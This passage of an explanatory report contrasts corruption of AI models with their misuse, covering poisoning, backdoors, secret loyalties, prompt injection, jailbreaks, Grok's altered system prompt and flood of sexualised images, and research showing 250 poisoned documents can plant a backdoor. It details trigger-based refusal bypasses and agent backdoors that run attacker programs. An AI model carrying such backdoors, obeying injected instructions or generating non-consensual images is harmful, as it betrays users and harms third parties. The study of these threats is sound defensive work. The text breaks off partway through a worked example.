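# Model corruption and model misuse: how the two threats to AI systems differ

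## What corruption and misuse mean

Model corruption and model misuse are two ways people turn an AI model to harmful ends. Corruption is a secret or unauthorised change to a model, its training data or its standing instructions that alters how the model behaves. In misuse, someone seeks a harmful result from a model that works as its developer built it to. Both can produce harm through the same software, and even in response to the same prompt.

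Suppose two people each ask an AI coding assistant to write a program that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals. The first is a bookkeeper at a small clinic who wants to protect the patient records on her laptop. Somebody has tampered with the data her assistant was trained on. The program it gives her works, but it builds its encryption keys from numbers an outsider can guess, so anyone who knows of the flaw can read the records. The second person is an extortionist. Nobody has tampered with his assistant, and it works as its developer intended, giving him a sound program with strong keys. He runs the program on a hospital's servers as the core of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

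*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, opens with a fictional, much larger version of the bookkeeper's case. In the story, set in late 2028, Chinese intelligence officers flood public code repositories with text that gets past a leading developer's data filters. The coding agent trained on that text plants subtle bugs whenever it encounters signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. The bugs are no more frequent than in ordinary AI-written code. The developer takes about nine months to find out, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest.

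In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a system able to write working code can also help write malware. They report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

### How developers make a model, and where others can change it

Whether a person can change a model or only use it depends largely on when they reach it. Developers start by collecting text, code and images from across the internet, then clean and filter them. There is no model to misuse yet, but an outsider can already corrupt the future model without breaking into anything, by planting data in the training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This is called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue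 of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one way to do it. Publishers of training sets sometimes supply only a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and put their own material there. The attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the filters or have the effect they want.

In pretraining, the developer's computers run through billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. When it gets one wrong, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a reviewer cannot identify a behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads code. Anything the model has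 learned from poisoned text is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. It may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has some abilities that the developer would rather not make available. Fine-tuning is further training on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, such as ideal answers that people have written, or pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers use it to make the model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Trained refusals are one of a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with such requests. Others include filters on the model's inputs and outputs and checks on who holds an account.

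An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data can shape a model's behaviour more precisely than one who plants poisoned text on the web. Most of this data is private, so the attacker will usually need a job at the company or a stolen login. An insider can also read the filtering code and write examples that evade it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data, because they expect poison to come from the public internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. An insider might try to give the model a secret loyalty, a trained tendency to advance one party's interests without telling the people who rely on the model.

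The finished weights are computer files, so an intruder could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one. Developers can guard against this with a signature, a cryptographic mark showing that a file is exactly what its publisher released. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A person with a downloaded copy can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. This changes the model, but the person is knowingly changing their own copy.

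Next, an operator, which may be the developer or another company, builds the model into a product. The operator adds filters and tools and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every user's message. Editing a few sentences of the system prompt can change how the product behaves for every user without changing the weights. Anyone with permission to edit the text can do this, even without any knowledge of machine learning.

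An ordinary user of a hosted model cannot change its training data, weights or system prompt and can only send it messages, but that is enough for misuse. Sometimes a plain request works, as it did for the extortionist. If safeguards block the request, the user may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Outsiders can also influence the model, because it receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, for example in a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest. The attacker changes the web page rather than the model, but the victim is the user, so the technique is hard to classify as either corruption or misuse.

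Developers keep training their models after release, partly on what users do with them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a patient group of users could exploit this by coaxing bad answers out of a model and giving them a thumbs-up, which would push later versions in the direction the group wanted. The group would have corrupted the model just by using the product.

### The security triad and the case it leaves out

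*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual triad of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means information stays with the people entitled to it. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means the system is running when people need it. Banerjee and Aarne apply the triad to AI with an example for each part: a thief copies a model's weights, an attacker plants a backdoor in a leading model, or an attacker overwhelms a data centre until the service goes down. They think integrity gets the least attention of the three. Companies prevent outages because they cost money at once, and the research organisation RAND has at least studied the threat of weight theft in detail.

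The bookkeeper's case is a failure of integrity. The extortionist's case has no obvious place in the triad, because he stole no secret, altered no file, and left the service running for everyone else. The definition of information security that NIST reproduces from US law lists unauthorised “use” among the things to guard against, but only to protect the same three properties. The triad is meant to protect a system and the people who depend on it, not people harmed by a system that is working correctly.

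Vassilev and colleagues deal with this by adding a category. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or score things, they sort attackers' goals into three groups that follow the triad, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. For generative AI, which produces text, images and code, they keep these three and add a fourth, misuse enablement.

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack in which someone interferes with a generative system to “force it to misperform against its intended objectives” and produce output that serves the attacker's objective instead. They add that such attacks exploit the trust that users and businesses place in the system. In misuse enablement, an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has put on its use, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. These restrictions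 include safety training and system prompts.

Misuse enablement is therefore narrower than misuse, since it requires getting around a restriction. The extortionist met no restriction, because many people have honest reasons to want a program that encrypts a folder. He is misusing the model without attacking it in NIST's sense.

Banerjee and Aarne cover only corruption. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. This definition depends on the condition of the system, whereas the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues starts from what the attacker wants, so the two can classify the same attack differently. A malicious prompt that makes an AI agent misuse its tools is an integrity violation under the NIST definition but not under Banerjee and Aarne's, because nobody has modified the model.

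The IAPS definition covers changes that are “secret or unauthorised”, so an authorised change still breaches integrity if it is secret. This matters because Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives as well as spies. A chief executive may have every right to order changes to the company's model, may be able to override the company's security controls, and could use that position to make the model serve their own interests. Such a change might be fully authorised within the company but secret from everyone who relies on the product.

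They then divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage degrades a model: the attacker makes it less intelligent, say, or wasteful of computing power. Routine performance tests tend to expose it, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone would bother at present, though they expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons. Subversion leaves the model capable and makes it serve the attacker. It comes in three grades:

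- A systematic ideological bias colours the model's answers on some range of subjects. Evaluators can find it by asking about those subjects repeatedly, though they may well disagree about what a neutral answer would be.
- A basic backdoor lies dormant until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing can miss it.
- A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model itself works out how to advance the attacker's interests from one situation to the next. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest threat in the long run, and judged in early 2026 that models were not yet capable of it.

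The bookkeeper's weak encryption keys could have come from sabotage, if the attacker only wanted the assistant to write poor code, or from subversion, if the attacker knew which numbers to guess and meant to read the files.

### Why the technique does not settle the matter

It would be convenient if each technique belonged to one class, with poisoning always a form of corruption and prompting always a form of misuse. The NIST catalogue does not bear this out. In their diagram of attacks on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues place data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under integrity and again under misuse, and they explain that one technique can serve different goals. (Their text index is less generous and lists only prompt injection under misuse.)

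Two of their examples show how this happens. An attacker can poison a code model so that it suggests insecure code, and the victims are the programmers who accept the suggestions. An attacker can also poison a model so that a certain word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak, which switches off the model's refusals for anyone who types it. In this case the user knows the trigger and wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give, and the victims are the people the user harms with it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did something similar to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by planting text in public code repositories.

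Other taxonomies have also had difficulty separating corruption from misuse. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists a "user-side" backdoor attack under misuse, alongside deepfakes and disinformation. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, classifies its eleven types of attack separately from their impacts because a single technique can fulfil several objectives. This approach seems sounder, because the same backdoor can involve both corruption and misuse. If it works as a jailbreak, planting it is corruption and typing its trigger is misuse, and an investigator needs to know about both acts.

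### Four questions to ask of a case

If the technique doesn't show whether a case is corruption or misuse, the surrounding facts may. The same four questions about those facts apply to every case that follows.

Four questions help distinguish corruption from misuse. The first is what someone changed, which may be the training data, the weights, the system prompt, a document that the model read, or nothing. The second is who had authority over it, since a person who retrains their own copy of an open-weight model and an intruder who retrains a company's copy may run the same code. The third is who was deceived or harmed. Victims of corruption usually include people who trusted the model, while victims of misuse are often people who had no contact with it. The fourth is whether a clean copy, meaning the same model without the suspected change, would have done the same. If the clean copy gives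 the harmful output in response to the same input, the change does not explain the harm.

| Question | The bookkeeper's assistant | The extortionist's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The training data, and through it the weights | Nothing |
| Who had authority over it? | The developer, who did not know of the change | The developer; the extortionist had only a user's access |
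| Whom did it deceive or harm? | The bookkeeper, who trusted the program, and the clinic's patients | The hospital and its patients, who had no dealings with the assistant |
| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Very probably not | Yes, since his copy was clean |

The "very probably" is needed because clean models make mistakes too. Bengio and colleagues list flawed code among the ordinary failures of current systems, and note that a system may answer the same input differently each time. A single program with weak keys therefore proves little. An investigator would have to give both copies the same request many times and compare how often the flaw appears. The spies in the 2028 story keep their bugs rare to defeat that comparison. The investigator also needs a copy known to be clean, which the developer may never have had if the poison was in the pretraining data.

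### Is misuse a breach of integrity?

A jailbreak does not violate a model's integrity in the narrow sense of the word. Most of the definitions of *integrity* in NIST's glossary of security terms concern data, and they generally require that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, sent or stored. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the file would still pass a signature check, and the next user gets the model that the developer released.

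Integrity also has a wider sense. In a separate entry, NIST defines *system integrity* as the quality of a system that “performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner”, free from unauthorised manipulation. If part of a model's intended function is to refuse to write malware, a user who tricks it into writing malware has impaired that function. Many AI security researchers use the word this way. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts any attempt to manipulate or corrupt a model's behaviour or outputs as an integrity attack. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats prompt injection, poisoned data and altered weights as attacks on “functional integrity”. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies both jailbreaks and backdoors under integrity.

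The wider sense has some merit, since failed safeguards are a problem for a developer even when the model file is intact. But it puts a trick that lasts for one conversation in the same class as a change that reaches every user. Villa and colleagues still distinguish the two by classifying a jailbreak as transient, because its effect ends with the session, and a backdoor as persistent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, place misuse in the overlap between safety, which for them deals with unintended harm, and security, which deals with deliberate attack. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues has separate entries for tampering, defined as secret interference with a system's development to influence its behaviour, and malicious use, defined as using something to cause harm on purpose.

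A jailbreak can count as a breach of integrity in the wider sense, but misuse by plain request cannot. The extortionist bypassed no safeguard and manipulated nothing, and the assistant performed its intended function without impairment.

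## Grok: altered instructions, then abusive images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was corrupted and then misused within a year. In May 2025 somebody altered its system prompt, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about something else. In late December 2025 users found that its image tool would readily undress people in photographs, and over the next few days it generated millions of sexualised pictures, many of them of real women and some of children. Both incidents happened largely on Grok's public account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can tag the account under a post and everyone can read the reply, so outsiders saw far more than they usually can when a hosted model goes wrong.

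### The altered system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account. xAI said in a statement that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic"; Gizmodo reproduced the statement in *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Users noticed quickly, because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles' shortstop, and got an answer about white genocide. The episode lasted a few hours.

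When one user asked Grok for an explanation, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to a news agency report on SpaceDaily. When CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss white genocide, according to eWeek. The prompt may have changed between the two conversations, but nobody outside xAI could check. Both answers are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour whether or not it is true.

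xAI gave its explanation on the Thursday night. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, and said that someone had got round its existing review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The company had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The South African-born Musk had himself accused the country's leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people. That doesn't establish who made the edit, and the only account of how it happened comes from xAI.

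Tampering with a system prompt takes much less effort than poisoning a training set, but it is also much easier to undo, since the company only has to restore the old text. This edit was noticed because it was crude enough to make Grok bring up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about statistics from a baseball podcast. An instruction that only slightly slanted answers to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

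xAI promised three remedies. One was stricter change control, the ordinary software practice of letting nobody alter a live system until someone else has approved the edit. xAI already had a review step, but a person with access could evidently skip it, and the company said that new checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without review. This goes most directly to the cause. It is less help if the person ordering the edit is senior enough to overrule the reviewers, which is the case that worries Banerjee and Aarne.

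xAI also put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could read them. Publication has an obvious gap: whoever secretly edits the live prompt isn't going to update the public copy. Readers would have to notice that Grok's behaviour no longer matched the published text. Publication does more against an instruction that the company has adopted on purpose and would find embarrassing to defend. The last promise was a monitoring team working around the clock, which makes sense after an edit at 3:15 in the morning, though it can only shorten an incident that has already begun.

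Two months later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI again removed a directive from Grok's instructions. If xAI had approved that directive, its new review process could have worked as designed and still let it through. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word. A reviewer can therefore mistake a harmful instruction for a harmless one. The remedy is to test a new prompt on many questions before it goes live, in addition to having someone read it.

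### The flood of images

xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) summarises. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, in front of her and her followers. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, found that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

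There are two serious estimates of how many of the images were sexualised, one by Conger and colleagues and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online hate and disinformation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH's figures.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
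| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people then checked a selection | AI-assisted sorting of the sample, scaled up to all the images |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

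The two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH counted more kinds of people over a slightly longer period. The lower figure is the safer one for images of women only. Neither is a count of non-consensual images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts. Its total may therefore include pictures of invented people, or of users who asked to see themselves in a swimsuit. But both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X, and leave out anything people made privately in its app or on its website.

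The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Even if every image was classified correctly, chance variation in the sample gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which presents a central estimate as a minimum. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still up on X on 15 January, and that others remained available by direct link after X had removed the posts.

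The victims included celebrities, politicians and ordinary users. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She says in a court complaint that several accounts asked Grok for sexual versions and that Grok posted them, some with the hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that she also alleges that when she complained, X at first hid the images only from her. She has not yet proved these allegations in court.

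### Restricting the tool

X first responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X did not change the product until 8 January, when it limited Grok's image creation to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this cut the number of images significantly, but Virginia's lawyers say that it "simply made that generation profitable".

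The following week, X said that nobody could prompt the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing anymore. The company also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rule did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

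Abusive images continued to get past Grok's restrictions. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people when the user said they had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). In November, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make such images and advised users on how to get past its limits (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026).

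Restricting a feature is a blunt defence, and these months show the usual difficulties. If the restriction doesn't cover every way to reach the feature, it mostly moves people to the ways still open. The company has to decide what is allowed, and users will test the limits. People who were doing no harm also lose something. But xAI had no better state to restore this time, unlike in May, because the tool was already running as the company had released it.

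### The four questions, asked twice

| Question | The prompt edit | The images |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The system prompt of Grok's account on X | Nothing in the model or its instructions; users supplied photographs and requests |
| Who had authority over it? | xAI, which says it had not approved the edit | xAI, which had opened the tool to all users |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | People who asked Grok a question and got a planted answer | The people in the photographs, who had usually asked Grok for nothing |
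| Would a clean copy have done the same? | No; Grok went back to normal once xAI had reversed the edit | Yes; no altered copy was involved |

The answers put the prompt edit under corruption and the images under misuse, but two of them need qualification. The claim that the May edit was unauthorized rests on xAI's word. But even if an executive had ordered it, the edit would still have been secret from people on X, which is enough to make it corruption under Banerjee and Aarne's definition.

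The image case also involves alleged deception. The two states accuse Musk's companies of assuring consumers that safeguards were in place when they were not. If so, the companies misled people about the product, but the users who requested the pictures knew what they were going to get.

### Was it misuse or bad design?

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, rejects the idea that users were to blame. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he says in the lawsuit. On this view, calling the episode misuse wrongly excuses xAI, because a company that builds a tool that undresses people in images on request cannot reasonably blame users for using it that way.

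xAI marketed a "spicy mode" and advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer questions that other systems reject. According to Vergnolle, its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia's lawyers quote Grok's published system prompts, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone under age. xAI had promised to be open about its prompts after the earlier prompt edit. Publishing them did not prevent the harm, but it helped xAI's opponents build a case about the images and made it harder for the company to blame an unknown employee.

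Virginia argues that most major developers designed their image tools so that nobody could make sexualised images with them, in order to prevent non-consensual ones. Virginia is a party to a lawsuit, however, and other companies have had problems too. Microsoft changed the model behind its Designer image tool in 2024 after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Stability AI, another maker of image tools, is a defendant alongside Musk's company in a class action over sexual images of children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Websites devoted to fake pornography also existed long before Grok, and the largest, MrDeepFakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. But Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, told the New York Times that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into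 a large platform.

The best evidence that xAI could have done more is that in January, about two weeks after the surge began, it introduced a rule against putting real people in revealing clothing. An earlier rule, even an imperfect one, would have stopped many of the plainly worded requests made in the first days of the year. These requests didn't bypass any safeguards, so, like the extortionist's, they fall outside what the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues calls misuse enablement.

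The images were still misuse by the users, even though they also resulted from a design failure by xAI. If Grok had undressed people when users asked it only to brighten the background, that would have been a design failure without misuse. Here, somebody picked the victim, found her photograph and typed the request. xAI decided how many people could do this, how little effort it took and how many others would see the result. The number of images rose sharply after a post by the company's owner and dropped when X began to charge, which suggests that the company bears most of the blame for the scale, even though a user is to blame for each picture.

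A user who has to defeat safeguards carries more of the blame than one who types a plain request into an open tool. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges, for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI says that Harwood engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, which, if true, increases his share of the blame. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company also focused on users when discussing the wider episode, telling the Associated Press that it would help the authorities to pursue "bad actors".

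Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a proposed class action from August accuses xAI of feeding Grok's abusive outputs back into its training. If the allegation is true, users' requests helped shape later versions of the model. That still wouldn't mean an outsider corrupted Grok, because xAI would have chosen the training data itself.

### Regulators and courts in December 2026

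By early December 2026 the main regulators had not reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and in February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Because the Online Safety Act puts duties on services where users share content with one another, Ofcom is asking whether X did enough to protect people from illegal images, not whether xAI should have built the tool differently. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

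The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December, and she asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

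In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states are seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices. California's attorney general announced an investigation in January but has given no public update since, according to Barmann. Women who appear in the deepfakes have brought a proposed class action in a federal court in California. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

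British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in London over fake sexual images and a video of her that users made with Grok after she criticised Musk and the platform. Her lawyers say this is the first attempt to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). They point to Grok's instructions, which forbid it to assist crime but place no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, and they say its makers chose this deliberately. Asato wants the court to make xAI install lasting technical measures against such images of her, which would make the developer responsible for preventing them whatever users type.

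## 250 poisoned documents in the training data

An outsider can poison a model's training data by publishing text that the developer later collects. This requires no access to the developer's systems, unlike the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions, which required access to xAI's. Researchers used to measure such poison as a percentage of the training data. That made the threat look smaller as models grew, because even 0.1% of a large model's training data is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the percentage hardly matters for a simple backdoor. 250 documents were enough for both the smallest model tested and the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text.

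### Teaching a model to write gibberish

The attacker in this study can place a fixed number of documents in the training data and write anything in them. Souly and colleagues assumed this access and inserted the documents themselves, at random positions. A real attacker would first have to get the documents through web crawling and filtering.

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Each model read about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, following a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of data. For each of the eight resulting combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained models with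 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was a crude one, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Researchers can measure this during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals shows up only after fine-tuning has trained the model to refuse.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text visibly deteriorates.

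The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on.

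### Why the count matters more than the share

All the models acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. If the share of poisoned documents had decided the outcome, the largest model should have been much harder to corrupt than the smallest.

The likely reason is that each poisoned document shifts the weights towards linking the trigger with gibberish, and most clean documents don't shift them back because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

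Souly and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, however, the model needed more of them. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate poisoned updates, however many poisoned examples each one contains.

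Later work supports the rule for some behaviours but not others. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. In its fine-tuning experiments, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the threshold was higher. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

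In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden fondness for a target such as Catholicism, and found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This version of their attack had no trigger, so every clean example could train the model against the behaviour, which may explain why the result differs from the 250-document finding.

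### A trigger that switches off refusals

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which an attacker might do by working for a contractor that supplies it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless requests, harmful requests followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. In one run, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, it complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger and refused all those without it, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

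The amount of clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning, even when it rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The team saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they poisoned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the curves they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Over the range they tested, an attacker would need only about three to five more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

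This backdoor corrupts the model so that someone can misuse it, like the universal jailbreak that Vassilev and colleagues describe. One person could plant the trigger and sell it to another, who then uses it. A developer can therefore try to stop the harm either by finding the poisoned documents or by recognizing the harmful request, which doesn't require knowing why the model agreed to it.

### Larger models and harder tasks

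The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. They did not establish whether the same number of poisoned documents would work on much larger models, whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product, or whether a more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never did so at any of the three sizes.

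A strong effect required far more poison. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 short documents, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. On a single try it did so about half the time. The trigger in this test was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a victim's own request. A rare string hidden in material attached to the request worked at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts.

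The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and for harder ones the number needed may vary with model size. In single runs with the rare string, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 0.8% in the 4-billion one, which had read more clean text. With only one run each, the difference could be luck. But when the poisoned share was fixed at 0.1% and all three models read the same amount of text, the success rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, though the largest model they tested was a small fraction of the size of a leading one.

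### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

A worked example shows how hard it would be to find the poison by reading samples of the data. In the example, the average document has 1,000 tokens, the training set contains 250 poisoned documents, and the reviewer picks documents at random.

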